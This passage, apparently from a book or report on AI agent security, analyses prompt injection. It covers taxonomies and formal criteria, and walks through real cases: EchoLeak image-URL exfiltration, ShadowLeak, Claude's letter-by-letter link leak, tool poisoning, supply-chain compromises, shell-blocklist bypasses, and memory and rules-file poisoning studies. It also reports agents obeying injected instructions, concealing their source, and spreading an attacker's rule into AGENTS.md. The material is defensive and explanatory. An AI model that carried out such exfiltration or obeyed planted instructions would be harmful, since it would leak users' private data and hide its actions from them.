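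Chang and colleagues therefore classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the rules of the system that reads it. They use nine yes-or-no distinctions, which give 512 combinations, and wrote an example of each combination for an imaginary email assistant. Some distinctions concern delivery, such as whether the attacker hides the text from the user, encodes it, splits it across several pages or makes it wait for a condition like a later request to pay an invoice. Others concern the aim, such as whether the attacker wants to change the agent's memory, and whether they want to leave the user's task intact so that nothing seems wrong.

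An injection can closely resemble ordinary content, because the injected instruction can be on the same topic as the user's task and leave the agent's sequence of actions unchanged. In one example, a user asks for a summary of an invoice for $500, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to report $50. The agent still produces one summary, and only the number is wrong, so a defence that looks for unexpected tool calls would find none. If the invoice itself gave the wrong total and contained no instruction, the result would be the same, but it would be misinformation rather than prompt injection.

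Content from a trusted source can still contain an injection if it goes beyond what the user or the system's rules allow. In one of the six published attacks that Chang and colleagues analyse, the attacker added a command in invisible characters to a legitimate skill, a file of instructions that a user installs for an agent. The user had chosen to trust the file but had not authorised the hidden command.

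This variety makes broad claims of protection hard to interpret, because a product may resist the common kinds of injection well but have little protection against the others. Chang and colleagues examined nine sets of test attacks and found that most concentrate on visible, direct commands delivered in one piece. Of the possible pairings of attack properties, 13% appeared in none of the nine sets.

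### Obedience and harm

An agent can obey an injection without harming its user. If a web page contains an instruction to end a message with a particular greeting, and Alice's assistant follows it, the injection has worked but has hardly breached her security. A definition of prompt injection therefore doesn't settle when obeying an injection counts as a security failure.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, examines this for leaks of private data. The traditional standard is noninterference, which dates from 1982. It requires that what an outsider observes never depends on secret information. Let r₁ and r₂ be two runs of a system, possibly with different secrets. Write Act for what the attacker puts in and Obs for what the attacker sees. Noninterference then requires, for every such pair,

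if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), then Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂).

For an agent, the secrets are the user's data and the attacker's input is the content the agent reads. Suppose a calendar assistant tells anyone who asks for a meeting when its user is free. Two runs with the same request but different calendars produce different replies, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is working as intended. Alice's assistant also violates it, since the reply to Bob depends on one of her files. An agent that only shows summaries to its user can satisfy noninterference. But any assistant whose job includes telling outsiders something that depends on private data will violate it, and most office work involves doing this.

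The usual way to relax the standard is declassification, in which someone writes a policy that names what the system may release, such as the calendar but nothing else. This can work well, but every task needs its own policy. Another option is to call an agent insecure whenever it obeys an injection. Dongol rejects this as imprecise, because the attacker may have learned only what an honest request would also have revealed.

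### A comparison with an agent that never obeys

Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The two agents are otherwise identical. Both follow a plan that a trusted planner fixes from the user's request before anyone else's text arrives, and both work under the same runtime monitor, a trusted component that allows or denies each tool call.

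A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same input but sees different outputs because the user's secrets differ. The real agent is relatively secure if the attacker can also use the reference agent to tell apart every pair of secrets that the real agent lets them tell apart. Both agents must start with the same private data, but the attacker may send the reference agent a different email. The idea comes from research on processors that can leak data by running instructions ahead of time. That research compares each program's leaks with those of the same program executed in order.

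In the Meeting Reply example, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. In a second example, Reset Code, the agent also has access to a private reset code from another task. The attacker injects an instruction to include the code, and the agent obeys again.

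| | Meeting Reply | Reset Code |
|---|---|---|
| Secret that differs between two runs | The calendar | The reset code |
| What the attacker receives from the real agent | A different calendar in each run | A different code in each run |
| Whether any email gets this from the reference agent | Yes, a genuine meeting request | No |
| Relatively secure | Yes, against this injection | No |

The attacker in Meeting Reply gained nothing that a polite request would not have produced. In Reset Code, an agent that kept to its plan would not have revealed the code in response to any email, so the injection caused the leak. The favourable verdict on Meeting Reply applies only to the injection in that example, and Reset Code shows that it can quickly change when the agent holds something else worth stealing.

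Dongol used this method on 25 small agents and verified every result with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One general theorem is that, under stated assumptions, a monitor can secure any plan by withdrawing the tools an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The proofs are only as informative as their assumptions about what the attacker sees. In one example, an injected email makes the agent call an internal tool that works only if Alice has switched on a certain setting. The attacker learns nothing if the outcome is hidden, but a visible error message would reveal the setting.

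Relative security and a release policy give the same result for both examples if the policy permits releasing only the calendar. Relative security has the advantage that nobody has to write a policy, because the agent's plan serves as one. The weakness is that a careless plan can permit leaks. For example, an agent that plans to send Alice's calendar to everyone who writes to her still satisfies relative security.

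### What relative security misses

The criterion's largest omission is hijacking that leaks no secret. An injection could make Alice's assistant delete her mail, order goods or give Bob the wrong starting time. These actions damage the integrity or availability of her data, but they fall outside the criterion because they need not reveal a secret. Relative security covers only confidentiality, as Dongol acknowledges.

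Even for confidentiality, the criterion ignores whether anyone authorised the particular disclosure. Alice allowed her agent to send the calendar to people who request meetings, but in Meeting Reply the agent sent it to someone who had not requested one. In a variant, the plan releases the calendar only after the sender repeats the request, and an injection gets the agent to skip this step. The variant also passes the criterion, because the attacker could have repeated the request. If Alice added the step to deter casual snoopers, the criterion does not count the loss of that protection.

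Relative security also doesn't always account for how much an attacker learns. Suppose an agent tells anyone who asks whether a single guess at a secret number is right, and an injection makes it send the whole number. For any two numbers, some guess would distinguish them, so the agent counts as relatively secure, even though one honest guess would usually have ruled out only one number. Dongol offers a stricter version in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secrets. Under that version, this agent is not secure, but Meeting Reply still is.

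A favourable verdict also does not measure overall safety. An agent whose monitor blocks every call passes, although it is useless. Taking away a permission can turn a pass into a failure. If the plan emails a secret report to the attacker by design, an injection that leaks the same report through a web request reveals nothing new, so the agent passes. Once the monitor forbids the email, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the web request counts as a leak and the agent fails.

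Many current agents are also outside its scope, because they have no fixed plan. Alice's assistant, for example, chose each step as it went along, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Developers would have to redesign the assistant to plan in advance before they could apply the test.

False facts also pass this test. Suppose the plan is to send the list of participants to whatever address appears on the venue's contact page, and someone has replaced that address with their own. The reference agent sends the list to the wrong person just as the real one does, because the attack doesn't require either agent to obey an instruction. The leak comes from the plan, which made the recipient of Alice's data depend on a web page.

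## Borrowed authority: how an injected agent misuses its permissions

An attacker who injects an instruction into an agent can use only the permissions the agent already has. If a web page contains a command to mail Alice's contracts to a stranger, her assistant can comply only because she has already let it read her files and send mail. An agent that could only look up train times might be just as easy to fool, but the attacker would gain very little.

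A program's authority is the set of actions it can take and data it can access with its credentials and permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that an agent's authority can be much wider than its task. In its example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment system may accept both the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. This example involves no attacker, but an attacker who can influence the agent exploits the same gap between what its credentials permit and what the user asked for. Engineers knew about that gap long before language models existed.

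### A compiler with two masters

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the computer architect Norm Hardy, describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for it to write debugging information to. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

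The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the output file for debugging information. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found the licence and allowed it, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Checking file names would not have solved the problem. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the engineers added the licence.

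Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources. Each user lent it their own permissions by running it, and the licence added access to SYSX. Its programmers meant it to use the licence for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output, but the program had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a term the NCSC later adapted in its warning about language models.

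Security researchers now describe the compiler's licence as ambient authority, meaning permissions that apply to everything a program does, no matter who prompted the action. The alternative is a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, even if they knew the file's name.

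Tymshare first tried a smaller repair, a system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using for each file. This fixed the original problem, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and there were permissions for things other than files.

### The assistant as deputy

Alice's assistant has ambient authority over her mail and files because the harness uses her credentials for every call the model produces. When the harness asks the mail provider to send a message, the provider accepts the credentials as valid, whether the message began with Alice's request or with a sentence on the venue's website. The web editor is then like the Tymshare user, who had no access to the billing file but could supply text to a program that did.

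The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler. Hardy's colleagues knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. Nothing in a tool call identifies whose authority should apply, because the model computes the call from the whole context. If the harness let the model declare whose authority it was using, an injected instruction could include the declaration. The attacker also has more options, because a web page can include instructions for any series of calls that the tools allow, while the Tymshare user could supply only a file name.

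Capabilities would still help. Suppose Alice's request came with one capability to read the workshop plan and another to reply to Bob's message. An injected command to mail her contracts to a stranger would fail because the assistant could neither open the contracts nor write to the stranger. An injected command could still make the assistant tell Bob the wrong time. Alice also did not know when she made her request that the assistant would need the venue's page, so someone would have to decide during the task whether it justified another capability, and the model is a poor choice for that decision once it has read other people's text.

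### Three ingredients of data theft

Few current assistants work with capabilities, so users need a way to judge which combinations of ordinary tools are dangerous. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send them the private data.

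Alice's four tools give her agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Her mail contains private data, and untrusted content too, because anyone can write to her. Fetching a page brings in untrusted content and can send data out in the requested web address. The obvious precaution is to take away a tool.

| Tool removed | Attack that ends | Task Alice loses | Theft that remains possible |
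|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Injection by email; theft of old messages | Finding out what Bob asked | A web page gets her files mailed out |
| Read files | Theft of her contracts | Looking up the starting time | An email gets her other messages forwarded |
| Fetch web pages | Injection from a page; leaks through requested addresses | Checking the parking | An email gets her files mailed out |
| Send mail | Mailing data to the attacker | Sending the reply | An email gets her data put into an address that the assistant fetches |

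Removing any single tool leaves the trifecta in place, because each ingredient comes from two of them. Alice has to remove a pair:

- Without mail and files, the assistant has no private data, but it cannot read Bob's questions or the plan.
- Without mail and web pages, it sees no untrusted content (provided nobody else can edit her files), but it still cannot read Bob's questions.
- Without sending and fetching, it can read Bob's message, find the starting time and draft an answer. Alice has to look up the parking and press "send" herself.

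The last option requires her to give up the least, and Willison thinks the same is true of agents generally. Vendors seem to agree. He lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the outbound channel.

No vendor can do this for a user who assembles the trifecta from separate products. Willison's main worry about MCP, the common standard for connecting tools, is that it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Sometimes a single connection is enough to create the trifecta. GitHub's MCP server could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also open pull requests (proposed changes to code), which an attacker could use to get the private data out.

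### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's data. Researchers at the security company Aim found it in January 2025 and gave their account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Copilot searched the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for passages relevant to a question and put them into the model's context. Only employees could query Copilot, but an outsider could add text to the mailbox it searched by emailing an employee.

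The attacker sent an employee one long email covering several routine subjects, such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would retrieve part of it for many different questions. The email never mentioned an AI and read like instructions to its human recipient, and Microsoft's classifier for catching injections let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those subjects, Copilot retrieved the email into its context alongside internal documents. The email instructed Copilot to take the most sensitive information in that context and put it into a web address.

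Copilot had no tool for sending that information anywhere, so the researchers used the employee's browser. When a chat window displays an image, the browser requests the image from its address, and whoever runs the server at that address can read everything in the request. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but not links written in a less common notation. The page also had a content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams domain was, and a preview service there would fetch any other address on request. The browser sent its request to Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

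One earlier version of the attack required the employee to click a link, and another required them to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The final version required neither. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the image had come from. The attacker could obtain anything in the context, including the conversation so far and every document Copilot had retrieved. Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to open files on its behalf, which is the problem Hardy described.

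Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, with no action needed from customers. It reported no known exploitation. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) mention reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, and that Microsoft added options to restrict external communication. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

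Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used. But Aim sells protection against such attacks, and the products on Willison's list had leaked data before. EchoLeak was new because the victim did not have to click anything or direct Copilot to the hostile email. Reddy and Gujral treat it as the point where prompt injection stopped being theoretical. That is fair if they mean a working attack on a widely used product, but nobody is known to have lost data.

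Reddy and Gujral expect that a stricter list of image sources would have stopped the theft, but do not expect that labels around external text would have been enough. They ran no experiments, and their analysis is not entirely consistent. They say the attack would fail if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, yet their table of defences does not mark this measure as effective against the theft. Their first statement seems right, since the measure removes the untrusted content. The drawback is that Copilot would sometimes ignore a relevant message from a customer.

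A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions got the agent to collect data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing.

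### Why outbound channels are hard to list

The Teams preview service was not a tool, and whoever approved its domain for images probably did not see it as a way to send data to strangers. Willison calls the possible channels for leaking data "almost limitless", because any web request can carry information, including one that loads an image. A flaw in Claude, published in July 2026, shows that even a rule designed to prevent such leaks can fail to stop one.

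Claude's chat product can remember facts about its user and read web pages with a tool called web_fetch. If the model could open any address it wrote, an injected instruction could make it send those facts to an attacker by including them in the address of the attacker's site. Anthropic therefore allowed web_fetch to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. Ordinary code enforced this rule, so text on a web page could not override it. Willison had been impressed by the design.

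But the tool could also open links that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another page of letters. He claimed on the site that an AI assistant had to identify its user by navigating to the user's profile letter by letter. Claude did so, and the site's log of requested pages spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Paul made the trap harder to notice by showing these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

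Every address in this attack was one that the attacker had written in advance. The information was in Claude's choice among them. If each page offers k links, a path of n links can convey any of

kⁿ

different messages. With 26 letters, five steps are enough to distinguish nearly 12 million. A filter that inspected each request for private data would have found only a link to an ordinary page.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by no longer letting web_fetch follow links from the pages it fetches. This makes the tool less useful, since people usually read a website by following links. An attacker could in principle still extract a little information by getting several pages into the search results and watching which one Claude opened, though this would be far slower.

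Lists of approved domains have failed in other ways. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, upload the user's files to an attacker's account. Cowork could send files only to approved domains, but one of these was Anthropic's own service for developers, where the attacker had the account. A Salesforce agent accepted images from a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers bought the domain. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to its own user without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when the user opened the mail. Domain names have the same weakness Hardy found in file names, because a domain name does not determine who will be able to read what arrives there.

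### Meta's Rule of Two

Theft is only part of what an injected agent can do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends Willison's trifecta to actions that change something. It considers three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

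Meta says that until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these in one session (a single run with a fresh context). An agent that needs all three should not work on its own and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant much like Alice's that receives a spam message with an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, but this fails if a trusted friend forwards a hostile message or loses control of their account. The developer can remove B by running the assistant in a test environment without real mail, but that is of no use to Alice. For her, the practical choice is again to restrict C, either by limiting new messages to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

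The rule allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. Meta's example is an agent that browses the web with A and C, then permanently loses the ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. The order matters because hostile text from the web stays in the history. Meta's example mentions only switching off communication, but by the rule's logic the agent must also lose the ability to change the internal systems. Otherwise, an instruction it read on the web could still make it damage them.

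### Agents that leak nothing and still do damage

Suppose Alice has a second assistant that tidies her mailbox. It can read, file and delete messages, but cannot send mail, fetch pages or display images. A stranger's email contains an instruction to delete every message about an overdue invoice, and the assistant deletes them.

The trifecta does not cover this case, because the assistant has no outbound channel. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that his test covers only theft and welcomes Meta's addition of state changes for that reason. Under the Rule of Two, the mailbox assistant has all three properties, so it should not delete anything unsupervised. The deleted mail might be recoverable if the provider keeps it for a while. An assistant that altered a few figures in a spreadsheet could do more lasting harm, because nobody would know there was anything to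 restore.

The Rule of Two can miss such cases too. Suppose an agent at a community centre reads booking requests from a public web form and updates a public timetable. It has no private data, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it has only A and C. Yet one request with an injected instruction could empty the timetable. Meta could answer that the timetable is a sensitive system because people depend on it. The rule would then cover this case, but B would include anything whose loss would matter, and the developer would have to foresee the harm to apply the rule correctly.

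An agent that can neither change anything nor communicate externally passes both tests, but it can still mislead its user. The invoice injection from the previous section, which makes the agent's summary give the amount as $50 instead of $500, needs only A and B. Alice then pays the wrong amount on her own authority. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the lesser outcomes that its rule does not address. It is often a lesser outcome, but the harm depends on what the user does with the answer.

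Both tests are therefore most useful for ruling out dangerous combinations. An agent that fails either needs a restriction or supervision, but one that passes may still need protection against other harms. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to established principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced an optional setting that applies the trifecta's lesson directly by restricting ChatGPT's external communication (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Organisations could use it from February 2026, and it began to reach personal accounts in June.

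Under Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads web pages only from stored copies, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. A web address containing Alice's data would never reach the attacker's server. ChatGPT also cannot show images in ordinary answers, which closes the kind of channel EchoLeak used. The setting turns off agent mode, file downloads for data analysis, and Deep Research, the feature ShadowLeak attacked. It also stops users from giving network access to code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor. Willison praises the design because these limits are deterministic, meaning that fixed rules enforce them and they don't depend on the model's judgement.

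OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the risks that remain when the setting is on. A stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection and make an answer wrong. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot escape, since risk may remain from connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The setting does not affect network access in the coding agent Codex. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically switch off every app, and administrators have to decide which ones are safe.

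OpenAI advises those administrators not to let even a trusted app write anything unless they can confirm that a malicious person would not see the effect. Changing state can also be a way of communicating. For example, a comment on a shared document changes the document and is also a message to everyone who can open it.

Lockdown Mode has considerable drawbacks. Search results may be out of date or missing, and on personal accounts the mode also blocks live access to outside services where that access conflicts with its protections. OpenAI says the mode is not meant for everyone, and in its announcement named executives and security teams at prominent organisations as typical users. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. The default product does have other protections, including some against leaks through web addresses, but OpenAI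 would have little reason to offer the stricter mode if it thought these were enough for everyone.

With a comparable setting, Alice's assistant could still read Bob's message and her workshop plan and draft a reply, if her employer allowed access to both. It might get the parking information from an old copy of the venue's page, and Alice would have to send the reply herself. A hostile sentence on that page could still put a false answer in the draft.

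## Poisoned tools, lasting memory and spread between agents

In the previous sections, hostile text reached agents through emails or web pages they read during a task. Many agents also receive text from the makers of their tools, from notes they saved during earlier tasks and from other agents. These connections, which a model on its own lacks, let an attacker change how an agent uses a trusted tool, affect a task weeks after the user deleted the hostile email, or reach an agent that never read that email.

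### Instructions in a tool's description

The harness puts the description of every tool on an MCP server into the model's context, and the server's owner can write anything in those descriptions. The model uses them to decide when to call each tool and what arguments to pass, so they have to influence its behaviour.

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), a warning from the security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions in these descriptions. The researchers connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's description contained an instruction to read two of the user's files and pass their contents in an extra argument. One file held credentials for other tool servers, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote computers. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor sent the contents of both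 files to the server. It first asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window left out most of the arguments, including the key.

The researchers then connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that again offered only addition. The addition tool's description contained a false claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor sent the user's messages there, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack worked without Cursor calling the addition tool. In the same way, a currency converter that Alice once connected to her assistant could redirect her reply to Bob, and the list of tools used would include only her mail provider's tools. Willison links such attacks to the confused deputy problem, because the attacker uses authority that the user gave to something else.

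A poisoned tool description is a prompt injection, because a server's owner may explain how to use their own tool but has no authority to give instructions about anyone else's. A harness cannot solve this by making the model ignore all instructions in descriptions, because legitimate descriptions also contain them, such as an instruction to write dates in a certain format. The same problem arises when a user tells a coding agent to follow a README.

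Approval at installation gives limited protection, since the tool's owner can change the description later. Invariant Labs recommends that the harness store a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) of the approved description and refuse the tool if the hash no longer matches. This prevents silent changes, but a description that was malicious from the start would still match its hash. Invariant Labs also recommends that users see the full descriptions and that harnesses control the flow of data between servers, and it sells tools for controlling that flow. Its demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it works.

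### Malicious code behind an honest description

A tool can have an honest description and still run malicious code. In September 2025 someone published postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. Postmark says it had no connection with the package, whose author built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied every message to an outside server.

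An agent using the package would have written the right message to the right person, and the tool's code would have added the hidden recipient. Even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented this, because the attack did not act on the model.

The scale of the theft is uncertain because nobody counted the stolen emails. A widely quoted estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 a day rests on guesses about usage. According to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), a researcher at Koi, the security company that discovered the malicious code, started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that about 300 organisations were using the package and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports a total of 1,643 downloads before npm removed the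 package.

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 probably affected many more machines. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, and some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically. On 24 March, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions appeared to search the computer for passwords, login keys and cloud credentials, and send them to a server the attackers controlled.

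The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's account of the incident, says a compromised version of Trivy ran in the same environment as the steps that published new releases. There it could read LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, which the attackers then used to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

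LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and gives separate times for the first user report and its own response. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, since one automated system may download a package many times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions.

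Neither incident required a prompt injection, and both kinds of attack existed before agents. These attacks are especially dangerous for agents because of what the affected software can access. An agent's mail server handles every message the agent sends, and a library that connects to many model providers often runs on a machine that holds the keys for all of them.

### Bugs that a model's output can trigger

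Agents can also have ordinary programming errors that an attacker can exploit through the model. MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, includes a tool that checks shell commands against a list of forbidden patterns before running them. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) warns that an attacker can get around this list, for example by encoding the command or using a different syntax.

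An instruction injected into a document that the agent summarises could therefore trigger any command that the agent's process has permission to run. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-2256 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center had received neither a patch nor a statement from the vendor when it published its warning on 2 March 2026.

This repeats the mistake behind SQL injection. The mistake is easy to make because the model's text looks like the program's own output, even when an attacker's prompt injection has shaped it.

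The CERT Coordination Center recommends replacing the list of forbidden patterns with a strict list of permitted commands. That is generally safer, but the software has to apply the list to everything that can run. Cursor had a setting that let its agent run commands on a permitted list without asking. CVE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-22708, reports that before version 2.3 some built-in shell commands could run without being on the list.

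An injection could use those commands to change environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they run. A command on the permitted list might then do something the user had never agreed to. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3, and an assessment in the January 2026 entry listed no known exploitation.

### How one injection affects later sessions

Suppose Alice's assistant can save facts about her for later. On Monday it reads a web page with an injection that makes it save a note that Alice wants all exported files uploaded to a website. On Friday she asks it to export the list of workshop participants. The harness retrieves the note as relevant and adds it to the context, where it looks like something Alice once said. The assistant uploads the list, although the web page is no longer in its context and Alice may have forgotten that the assistant read it.

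Chang and colleagues point out that this can defeat a defence that restricts untrusted sources. The agent's memory may count as a trusted source, even though the instruction stored there came from an untrusted web page. A defence must therefore also control what enters the memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover such attacks.

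One published attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as the user had asked, then followed an injected instruction to ask whether the summary was helpful. Any answer caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction that affected later conversations. Chang and colleagues note that the user still received the summary, so nothing seemed to have gone wrong.

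Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide such an attack into stages. Let M be the stored memories and U the user's input in one session, including any attached document. W is the process that chooses new memories to store, R retrieves memories for a later input U′, and G is the model that produces the reply y. Then

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker controls only the document inside U. The attack succeeds if W stores the attacker's false memory, R retrieves it for a later request, and G acts on it.

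To find effective attacks, the researchers had one model propose wordings and another explain why the unsuccessful ones had failed. This produced a reusable template that an attacker could combine with different false memories and documents. Because many systems retrieve memories by similarity, the researchers could also reword a false memory to resemble the requests it was meant to affect.

They tested whether six models would store false memories from 700 combinations of a document and an attacker's goal. In 500 of these, the goal was to change the assistant's behaviour, for example by making it believe that the user preferred a certain brand. The other 200 concerned actions, such as handling files. For the later stages, they used 400 of the false memories in new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were on a related topic.

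| Outcome | Behaviour, range across models | Actions, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Model stores the false memory | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| System retrieves it for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Model acts on it once retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All three stages succeed, related request | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| All three stages succeed, unrelated request | 0–1.0% | 0–5.0% |

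The models differed most in how often they stored false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of those about actions, while GPT-5.4 stored 97.0%. But when a related request brought such a memory into its context, Sonnet still acted on it 60% of the time. Its safety in this test therefore came mainly from rarely storing these memories. False memories had little effect on unrelated requests, so an attacker who wants Alice's participant list needs to plant one about files or exports.

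The figures also depend on the harness. GPT-5.5 stored false memories much less often when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini product.

The researchers also tried some of the successful attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. This is good evidence that laboratory results can carry over to real products, but it does not show how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

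Warnings in the developer's instructions protected some models better than others. An automatically optimised warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored behavioural memories to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning. With the same warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none, even under the adapted attack.

### Memory files that already contain an attack

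In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once an attacker's text is already in a coding agent's standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, or in other files it consults. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules in it. The first required new Python files to include code that printed the user's private login key. The second called for an outdated software package with known vulnerabilities, and the third required the agent to recommend a particular credit card. They then gave the agent an ordinary request about programming or personal finance, ten times for each model and rule.

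| Agent and model | Wrote code that prints the key | Installed the vulnerable package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, so small differences mean little. The columns are also hard to compare because each rule was in a different file, and the harness loaded only one of them automatically. The test of whether the model would expose the key is milder than a real theft, since the planted code only printed the key and an attacker would still have needed a way to collect it. But the results show that a model can refuse an obviously malicious rule and still obey one that looks like routine project setup. Opus 4.7 never wrote the code that printed the key, but it installed the vulnerable package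 in nine of ten trials.

GPT-5.2's rate for the package was 0% because it left the installation to the user, not because it was more secure. It still treated the rule as legitimate. In one example, it also copied the attacker's requirement into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. The harness loads AGENTS.md at the start of every session, whereas the agent read the original file only when it was relevant.

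An agent's own work can also reinforce an attack. When Gadgil and colleagues ran two programming sessions with an unrelated request in between, Haiku 4.5 wrote the code that printed the key in 60% of the first sessions and 100% of the second. They attribute the increase to the file from the first session, which already contained the code and made the rule look like normal practice.

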